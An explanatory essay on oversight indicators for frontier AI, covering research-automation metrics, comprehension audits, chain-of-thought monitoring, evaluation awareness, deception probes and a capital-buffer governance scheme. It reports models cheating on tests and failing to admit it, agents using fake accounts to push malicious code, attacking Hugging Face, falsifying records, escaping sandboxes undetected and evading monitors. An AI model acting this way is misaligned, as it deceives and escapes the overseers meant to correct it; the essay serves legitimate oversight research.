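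OpenAI publishes a wider range of figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday is eight hours, so this is roughly one agent per person running around the clock. The figure measures how long agents ran, not how much they accomplished, so an agent that spent eight hours repeating the same failed command would add a full workday to the count.

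Success rates are closer to what a supervisor wants to know. Between January and July, OpenAI's agents generally became more successful at tasks in several ranges of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's classifier left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published rates are too high if agents fail more often on those tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, which suggests people still chose the direction of research.

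The intervention rate is also hard to interpret. If it fell from 50% to 20%, the agents might have become more reliable, or the researchers might have stopped looking closely. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a researcher can also intervene without understanding the code, for example by asking the agent to try again after seeing an error message. An overseer could investigate why the rate fell by having experts check a sample of tasks in which nobody intervened. If the share of these tasks with serious faults stayed the same while interventions fell, the agents would probably have improved.

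According to OpenAI's figures, after the company imposed stricter security on its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. A supervisor who watched only the Astra figure would have seen a sharp slowdown, although the total barely changed. The restriction concerned one dangerous model, so researchers weren't evading it when they found other uses for the idle machines. But if a future limit were meant to slow AI research as a whole, the supervisor would have to watch the total.

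### From a reading to a limit

Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both contain thresholds for automated research. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when its effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. According to SaferAI, OpenAI's framework also includes a threshold for AI that produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

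Nobody has published a way to convert the companies' regular figures into these terms. A reader who knows that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research work can't tell how close the company is to its threshold, or whether 50% would cross it. Confirming that a threshold has been met can also be slow. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that it had met the condition.

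In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported that neither company had proposed thresholds at which its published metrics would trigger limits. They also object that Chan and colleagues' metrics are lagging proxies with no clear point at which automation becomes excessive. Calling them all lagging is slightly unfair, since Chan and colleagues regard the research tests as leading indicators, but the objection about thresholds is sound. Any particular threshold would be hard to justify. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it.

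They solve this by setting the threshold on human understanding. In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and question the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The staff can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. Together, they must be able to explain the design of the research, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They must also understand the results well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

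The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff fix the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. The staff hear about an audit only shortly before it happens, so that they have little time to study work they didn't understand when they approved it. They can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A failure can't count against anyone in a performance review.

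Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they work from samples. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail and the auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits are necessary:

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
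|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of a company's projects lacked human understanding, seventeen audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem. If only 5% did, they would miss it 42% of the time. Auditors could improve their chances by focusing on projects that showed signs of hurried review, but they would still need some random audits to measure the trend. That measurement would be imprecise, because one failure in 17 random audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 27%.

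There is some evidence of the problem these audits address. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer review comments per line. They also cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. Review comments are only a proxy for understanding, since good code may need few of them, and learning a library is different from supervising agents in a familiar system. But they also quote an OpenAI researcher who admits he barely looks at raw code any more.

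Comprehension audits are untested, and there are two main reasons to doubt them. First, staff could fully understand their work and still build something dangerous, or build it very fast. A company could pass every audit while its research went ten times as fast as before, so the audits would complement measures of acceleration rather than replace them. Second, examiners may disagree about what counts as adequate understanding, as bank examiners do about management, and a company with a release at stake would have a strong incentive to contest a failure.

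Auditors would need months inside a company to learn enough to ask good questions. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving embedded auditors meaningful internal access, which would make such audits practical. But as of October, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published assurance scheme that requires a frontier developer to stop work if its staff can't explain what they have built.

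## Indicators drawn from model behaviour and internals

Staff can understand every part of a training run and still not know what the finished model will do, so overseers also measure the model itself. They can examine its *actions*, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends; its *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting; and its *activations*, the numbers its network computes for each word it reads or writes.

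Suppose an agent has to make a program pass a test, and it rewrites the test instead. Each place could tell an overseer something different:

| Place | What the overseer computes | What a reading is evidence of | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Share of runs in which the agent breaks a rule | What the agent does in conditions like these | Why it did so, or what it would do elsewhere |
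| Chain of thought | A monitor's score for how suspicious the text is | Plans and beliefs that the model wrote down | Reasoning that it never wrote down |
| Activations | A classifier's score for one concept, such as deception | Whether a pattern linked to that concept is present | Concepts that nobody trained a classifier to find |

For a May 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts about these and other sources of evidence. AISI concluded that much of today's oversight depends on properties that will probably erode unless someone acts to preserve them.

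### Counting broken rules

AISI has also measured how often models cheat on hacking tests with explicit rules, giving five models 475 attempts each without prompting them to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 11% for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance. These figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

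More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the cheating rate depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. The New York official therefore couldn't estimate the cheating rate from her hacking score. She also couldn't rely on asking the models, because they identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

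A test that finds no bad behaviour is harder to interpret than one that finds some. In another set of tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI warned that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test, and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Even if a model sabotages nothing in 300 runs, its true sabotage rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company that gave it 100,000 such tasks a day would have about 1,000 cases of sabotage a day.

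During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Counts of actions alone can't settle this, because either cause would produce the same counts.

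### Seven indicators of loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a wider set of behavioural indicators. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the events that would signal an attack and then watch for them. The quantities in the table's last column are suggestions and do not come from the report.

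| Indicator | Behaviour | A quantity that might track it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | None directly, because it depends on motive |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users, manipulates operators or coordinates with other AI systems to get round human control | Messages between agents outside approved channels |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or omitting facts | Share of agents' reports that contradict the logs |
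| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Share of shutdown orders that fail in drills |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits | Attempts to use resources without permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations | Difference in rule-breaking between familiar and new tasks |
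| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually loses its alignment during deployment | Change in its results on a fixed test |

The seven categories cannot be measured separately as defined, because they differ in kind and their definitions overlap. Resource acquisition is an act that appears in a log, scheming is a motive, and drift is a change over time in any of the others. An agent that hides an error so that nobody replaces it is both deceiving people and preserving itself, and if it does so for a misaligned goal, it is also scheming. An overseer could therefore count one event as three separate warnings.

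Double counting matters because the number of indicators affects the warning level. The scale runs from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: no indicators observed anywhere.
- Level 1: indications only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator.
- Level 3: multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
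- Level 5: control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, and corrections don't work.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that all seven indicators had already appeared in real deployments as well as in experiments, which would put the level at 2 or higher. The level rises with the place, number and severity of incidents, but these short definitions don't quantify words such as "isolated" and "widespread". The level could also rise without any change in the models, because ten times as much use at the same incident rate would produce ten times as many incidents. That increase may justify a higher warning, but it isn't evidence that models have become less controllable.

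The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how the criteria can conflict. OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission, gained unauthorised access and falsified some records. The case therefore combined at least three indicators, and it harmed a real company, both of which are features of level 4. But the agents were taking a controlled test, which is a feature of level 1. An overseer using the scale would have to decide in advance which criterion takes priority.

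She would also have to decide what to do at each level. The scale is meant to help organisations agree on responses before a crisis, but the February report left concrete ways to reduce the risk to later publications.

### What written reasoning adds

A log may show that an agent deleted a file but not why. The agent's chain of thought can supply the reason, and a second AI model, used as a monitor, can read far more of it than people could. The monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score, and transcripts above a threshold go to a person or trigger a block. To measure how often the monitor misses violations or raises false alarms, researchers need transcripts for which they already know whether the agent misbehaved.

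In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere recommended monitoring models' chains of thought but warned that this method might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

A model's written reasoning is not a full record of what influenced its answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Omitting the hint doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. Later work found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. It also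 found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail even on tasks too hard for the model to do without writing its reasoning down. The experiments covered harmless behaviours and models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to dangerous behaviour in frontier models. The scoring method also has a loophole, because a model could get a perfect score by naming every possible factor as an influence.

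### How monitorability has changed

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it when it does something undesirable. Their report, which AISI published on 2 December, draws on tests of frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study:

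| Property | Measure | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without written steps | Time a strong student would need for the maths problems the model can solve | About 6 minutes at most | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Control over written reasoning | Whether the model can leave out specified content when told to | Weaker | Stronger, but hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words |
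| Detection from actions alone | Share of attempted escapes from a weak simulated sandbox that succeed without an alarm | Below 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer, unnamed developer's model) |
| Awareness of being tested | Share of runs in which the model considers whether it is in a test | No comparable figure | 96% (Claude Mythos 5.2, in one test) |

The first measure matters because a monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write. *Think Fast* (2026) had measured a similar quantity in June for 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. Without written reasoning, models could complete tasks of just over three minutes half the time, and that length had doubled about every 373 days. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The two studies used different tests and may not be comparable, but a jump of this size suggests that extrapolating the earlier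 trend would have given too little warning.

The 45% figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the model refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weak sandbox, undetected escapes made up about 16% of runs there. An earlier model that never refused and escaped undetected in 14% of attempts would have almost the same share of undetected escapes across all runs. That share is more relevant to what the model does under ordinary instructions, while the share of attempts is more relevant if someone has removed its tendency to refuse. AISI tested a version without the model's usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

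AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. It tested models' control over their reasoning by giving them explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Stack reports that, according to the system card, Astra is much harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output when the monitor sees the full context. In its safety overview, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed them to. It had seen no evidence of models hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and it found Astra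 less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

A supervisor should be cautious about taking those last two findings together as good news. As with defects in code review, the count of violations can fall because monitors miss more of them, so the supervisor also needs an estimate of how many they miss.

A separate test measures how well models can change their written reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words. It has more than 13,000 tasks, and 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% in March 2026, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Forkast reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

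In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what drives models' ability to control their written reasoning and to reason without written steps. Models reason better without written steps when they predict text better before further training, and some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, though it expects that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In some of its tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. A rise in either proxy is therefore an early warning, and an overseer still needs to test the monitors themselves.

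Giving a monitor more information can make it miss more violations. In a security simulation, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the transcripts that contained a violation when it could read only the actions. When it could also read the full reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. A plausible explanation in the reasoning may have led the monitor to treat a violation as acceptable, or the two related models may have shared blind spots. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the higher miss rate or give the number of transcripts, so the result may not generalize.

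Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, would have developers report exactly this difference, which they call uplift. They scored 21 candidate indicators on criteria that included how informative each was and how easily outsiders could verify it. They then chose one for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on:

| Condition | Indicator |
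|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | Outsiders' access to the reasoning and to details of the architecture |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score |
| The reasoning reflects what the model computes | Scores on a set of faithfulness tests |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| Reasoning adds something to actions | Difference in performance with and without the reasoning |

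This set is better designed than a list of unconnected scores because the earliest condition that fails shows where to look for the cause. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported all five indicators between them, but none had reported the full set. Most of the figures came from private tests that outsiders couldn't repeat. Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will discourage developers from letting monitorability decline, but they acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra anyway.

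### Measuring awareness of being tested

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens every indicator that comes from tests. Researchers can look for it in what the model writes. According to Exame, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The models could therefore distinguish this test from real work to some extent, but they also sometimes suspected a test during real work.

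A model may also recognise a test without writing so, so Anthropic has one AI system examine each test transcript with tools that read the model's internal state, and another score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Transcripts in which the model recognised a test but didn't act on it score lower, so 43% may understate how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test.

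The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without one, an official who knows only how often the model suspects a test can't correct the test result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't, and it suspects a test in 70% of tests but only 14% of real use. It would misbehave in 2.2% of tests and about 4.4% of real use, so the tests would show about half the true rate. If suspicion didn't change its behaviour, the 70% wouldn't distort the results. Suspicion could also make tests overstate misbehaviour, because a model may attack targets more readily if it thinks they are simulated.

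A developer could estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions and comparing the results. Researchers can also alter the activations linked to that awareness and see whether behaviour changes, but they would have to check that the alteration hadn't changed anything else.

### How an activation probe works

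A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether a concept is present. Networks store many concepts as overlapping patterns across their activations, so there is usually no single number that means deception. The probe uses a weighted sum of many numbers. Building one takes five steps:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as honest answers and answers that the model gave after researchers told it to lie.
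2. Run the model on each example and record the activations at one layer of the network.
3. Fit the weights so that the sum is high for lies and low for honest answers.
4. Choose a threshold using examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Test the probe on lies of a different kind.

In the usual version, with activations a, weights w and a constant b,

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

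Suppose there are only two activations, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is −0.5. An answer with activations 1.2 and 0.3 gives a sum of 1.6 and a probability of 83%. An answer with activations 0.1 and 0.9 gives a sum of −1.2 and a probability of 23%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe would flag only the first answer.

A *confusion matrix* sets the probe's alarms against the truth. This one covers 1,000 invented answers:

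| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The probe catches 90% of the deceptive answers and flags 2% of the honest ones, and 83% of its 108 alarms are correct. Its overall accuracy is 97.2%, but a probe that never raised an alarm would score 90%, because 90% of the answers in the sample are honest. Officials should therefore ask for the misses and false alarms separately. If deception were much rarer in use than in this sample, most alarms would be false, as can happen with any indicator of a rare danger.

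### What probes have found so far

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple material such as answers the model gave when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Given one deceptive and one honest response chosen at random, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

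Probes can also detect evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) found that probes could separate test prompts from real-world prompts inside the same Llama model. The probes correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, which suggests that the model already represented them as artificial.

Lie detectors do worse when tested on a wider range of lies. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* from seven datasets of lies and honest answers by four open models. They found that existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone didn't show whether the model had lied. These are the cases in which an overseer would most want evidence from the model's internals.

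Each layer of Llama 3.3 70B represents a word with 8,192 numbers, which a probe reduces to one sum. Any two internal states with the same sum get the same score, however much they otherwise differ, so the probe cannot detect a new kind of deception that changes the activations without changing the sum. It also cannot detect a danger that nobody thought to label, such as agents coordinating with one another. A probe may also learn to detect something that accompanied the lies in its training data, such as an instruction to lie, and miss a model that lies without one.

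Adding probes helps only with concepts that someone has thought of. Developers must also recheck each probe whenever they update the model, because training can change the patterns the probe relies on.

### Are internal readings worth having?

Internal readings could distinguish between states that look the same from outside, such as those of the two models that both scored 10% on the hacking test although one was holding back. If a probe for deliberate underperformance worked on both models, it could reveal the difference before the stronger one did any harm. Internal readings may also go wrong for different reasons from written reasoning, which makes them useful as a second indicator. They take little extra compute, since the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a weighted sum.

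The case against relying on them is that nobody has shown they work on frontier models in the situations that matter most. Researchers can tell a model to lie and label the result, but they have few confirmed examples of a frontier model deceiving people on its own initiative. A probe trained on instructed lies may not recognise uninstructed ones. The Llama results are encouraging but come from an older, weaker model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list evidence that AI systems can conceal their reasoning from tools that examine their internals.

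Limited access is a further obstacle. Outsiders can train probes on open models, but they need the developer's help for closed ones. Even written reasoning is hard to obtain, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily required AISI to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Zvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

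Outsiders may not need direct access for every internal indicator. Redwood Research wants developers to report how much sequential reasoning their architectures allow without readable text, including in prototypes they use only internally. An evaluator could check these reports without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees who have a way to report false claims.

Probes are harder to verify by interview, but the New York official could ask a developer to run them on test cases that she or an outside evaluator chose, and to report the misses and false alarms for each kind of case. For now, an alarm from a probe is a good reason to ask for transcripts and run further tests. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety unless the probe has caught the same kind of behaviour in cases unlike its training examples.

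## A capital-style buffer scheme proposed for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a July conference paper, adapts bank capital buffers into three measures of an AI model and proposes restrictions on the model's use that depend on their values. Probe alarms, and most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research, have no such fixed consequences. *Macroprudential* regulation aims to keep a whole industry stable, as opposed to *microprudential* regulation, which aims to keep each firm safe.

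The scheme covers models that developers use internally, because most product rules apply only at release. In the first layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, which passes each report to specialists with a prepared response plan. In the second layer, the three measures determine how tightly the developer must restrict a model. Mehta suggests two US agencies for the coordinator's work, but neither can compel developers to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

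### The three measures

*Effective compute-at-risk* (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that can't act on its own to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores 1. ECAR corresponds to a bank's risk-weighted assets. Evaluators give A and R each a range and use the upper end, so a developer that reveals less tends to get a higher ECAR.

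*Cumulative red-team hours* (CRTH) counts the time that testers have spent attacking the model:

CRTH = Σ h × ι × α

For each team of testers, h is the hours it works, ι is its independence from the developer (above 0 and up to 1), and α is its access to the model. Mehta's illustrative access weights are 1.0 for the model's full internals, 0.7 for permission to fine-tune it, 0.4 for an interface with raised usage limits, and 0.2 for an ordinary black-box interface.

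The *alignment robustness score* (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policies and limits its use of tools when testers pressure it or give it long tasks. Mehta describes what goes into the score but gives no formula.

### The worked example

Mehta's example is Model X, an imaginary research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and used by about 400 people inside one company. Its autonomy is 0.70 (range 0.55 to 0.85) because it has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code on its own. Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25) because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products.

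The central estimates for Model X give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The upper ends of the estimates give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ (3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25). The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X falls into it only because evaluators use the upper ends.

Three teams have tested the model:

| Team and access | Hours | Independence | Access weight | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own red team, full internals | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
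| Outside contractors, fine-tuning | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National safety institute, raised limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

In the strictest tier, a model needs at least 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, so it misses both. Four controls follow:

- The company isolates the model's network, and the model can write only to approved destinations.
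- The model loses its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit.
- The company can't give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators test it before anyone reassesses its tier.

This is far more specific than most of the company frameworks that SaferAI graded, and an official who received these readings would know what to require. But Mehta chose all the thresholds for illustration.

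He attributes Model X's place in the strictest tier to the developer's partial disclosure of its tools, which widened the range for autonomy (A). His numbers don't quite support this, because the tier depends on uncertainty about reach (R). If evaluators knew that A was exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the boundary, whereas knowing that R was exactly 0.15 would lower it to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, well below. The developer therefore couldn't move Model X out of the strictest tier just by disclosing the tools.

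The scheme also has no equivalent of the capital ratio, which shows exactly how far a bank falls short. Mehta sets a threshold for each measure but gives no rule for how much stricter the controls become when a model misses two thresholds instead of one.

### Isolated models and shared progress

Because ECAR is a product, one very small factor makes the whole result small. A frontier model in a sandbox has almost no reach, so its ECAR is near zero however capable it is. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for R for models above a capability threshold, and the coordinator recalculates ECAR whenever a model's reach changes. He doesn't say how small the minimum should be. If it were 0.01, a sandboxed model that took 10²⁷ operations to train and has an autonomy of 1 would have an ECAR of 10²⁵, a fifth of the strictest tier's threshold. The minimum would have to be 0.05 for that model to reach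 the strictest tier.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Before the attack, evaluators would probably have scored their reach at or near the minimum. Recalculating the score would have come too late, since OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later. Evaluators could instead include the chance that containment fails in the original score. If a model has a 10% chance of escaping, and its reach would then be 0.5, its expected reach is at least 0.05.

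The scaling of A and R causes a different problem. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous in a year, each developer's A would stay the same, because the most autonomous system still sets the value of 1, and ECAR would change only if C or R did. If Model X stayed the same while all the others doubled, its upper estimate for autonomy would drop from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. It would leave the strictest tier despite being as dangerous as before.

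Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for macroprudential purposes. It seems to work against them, because the scheme is meant to detect a build-up of risk shared by all developers. Measuring autonomy and reach against a fixed reference year would solve the problem, if evaluators let the values rise above 1.

C would still register larger training runs. But *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that more progress now comes from outside training, through extra computing power when a model is in use, better software around it, or access to restricted assets such as classified data. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Better software could raise A, but not if all developers adopted it at the same time.

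*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, but warns against choosing safeguards on that basis alone. Mehta combines compute (C) with other factors, but any error in C still causes a proportional error in ECAR. If a developer reports half its true compute, its ECAR is also halved.

### What the testing measures leave out

With Mehta's access weights, 100 hours of testing by company staff who have full access and are rated 0.5 for independence count as 50, while 200 hours by a fully independent team with black-box access count as only 40. This weighting could be reasonable if full access helps testers find many more faults, but Mehta has no data on how much it helps and calls the access weights placeholders.

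The weights give developers a reason to allow outsiders more access to their models. If both outside teams had full access to Model X, its total would have been 720 instead of 588 for the same hours of work. But a developer can make up for a lack of independent testing by doing more internal testing. Model X needs another 412 weighted hours, which the developer's own red team could supply by working about 1,370 more hours, less than a year's work for one person. A separate minimum for independent hours would prevent this.

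Mehta writes that CRTH should also reflect the testers' capability, but his formula has no term for it, so a leading specialist's hour counts the same as a beginner's. The formula doesn't include what the testers found either. He acknowledges that a heavily tested model isn't necessarily safer, and treats a low total as a sign of uncertainty. He also wants a pilot to discount hours that repeat other testers' work.

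Because the ARS is an average, it can hide a serious weakness. Model X behaves consistently on short adversarial prompts but gets worse on long tasks. Suppose it scores 0.95 on the short prompts and 0.29 on the long tasks, for an equally weighted average of 0.62. Its developer could reach the required 0.75 by raising the long-task score to 0.55, but the model would still be unreliable on the long tasks that agents mostly do. Also reporting the lowest component score would reveal this weakness, though evaluation awareness could still distort that score.

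### The surge index and the top tier

Mehta proposes a *Capability Surge Index*, the recent rate of change in the combined ECAR of the most important developers' frontier models. It is the counterpart to the credit-to-GDP gap, which guides banks' countercyclical buffers. Two faster signals supplement the index: models crossing thresholds on dangerous-capability tests, and how fast scores on standard agent tests are rising. The coordinator would tighten requirements across the industry during a surge and relax them in calmer periods. It would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it, as bank authorities can with the credit gap.

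The additional signals are essential because the ECAR part of the index has the same problem with relative scaling. The index could also rise when no model has changed. If it sums the ECAR of five equally large developers and the coordinator adds a sixth of the same size, the total rises by 20%.

According to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, the credit gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises. A surge index has no comparable record because there are no past AI crises on which to test it.

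Despite that record, authorities have largely ignored the credit gap. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities did not follow the Basel guide when setting their buffers. If they had followed it before the financial crisis, banks' reserves would have covered the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. The Federal Reserve had never raised its buffer since finalising it in 2016, according to American Banker's *The time has come to admit the countercyclical capital buffer can't work*. An AI coordinator with the same discretion might also leave requirements unchanged during a surge, when developers would object most strongly to tightening.

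As a partial solution, at least 17 jurisdictions have adopted or are adopting a buffer that is above zero in ordinary times, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). One reason is that authorities may not recognise a build-up of risk in time. An AI coordinator could similarly require moderate controls at all times and add to them in a surge, which would make it less dependent on an untested index. It could still relax the controls during a plateau, and Mehta thinks that doing so would help the scheme survive politically.

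Mehta's top tier is for *systemically important AI institutions*, companies whose failure or compromise would have serious effects across the AI industry. Each company's requirements would depend on its whole footprint as well as on each model. He suggests considering capabilities, concentration of compute and how many other systems depend on the company, but sets no numerical criteria.

Such a tier could be politically fragile. In March 2026, a panel of US financial regulators proposed making it nearly impossible to bring large non-bank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026).

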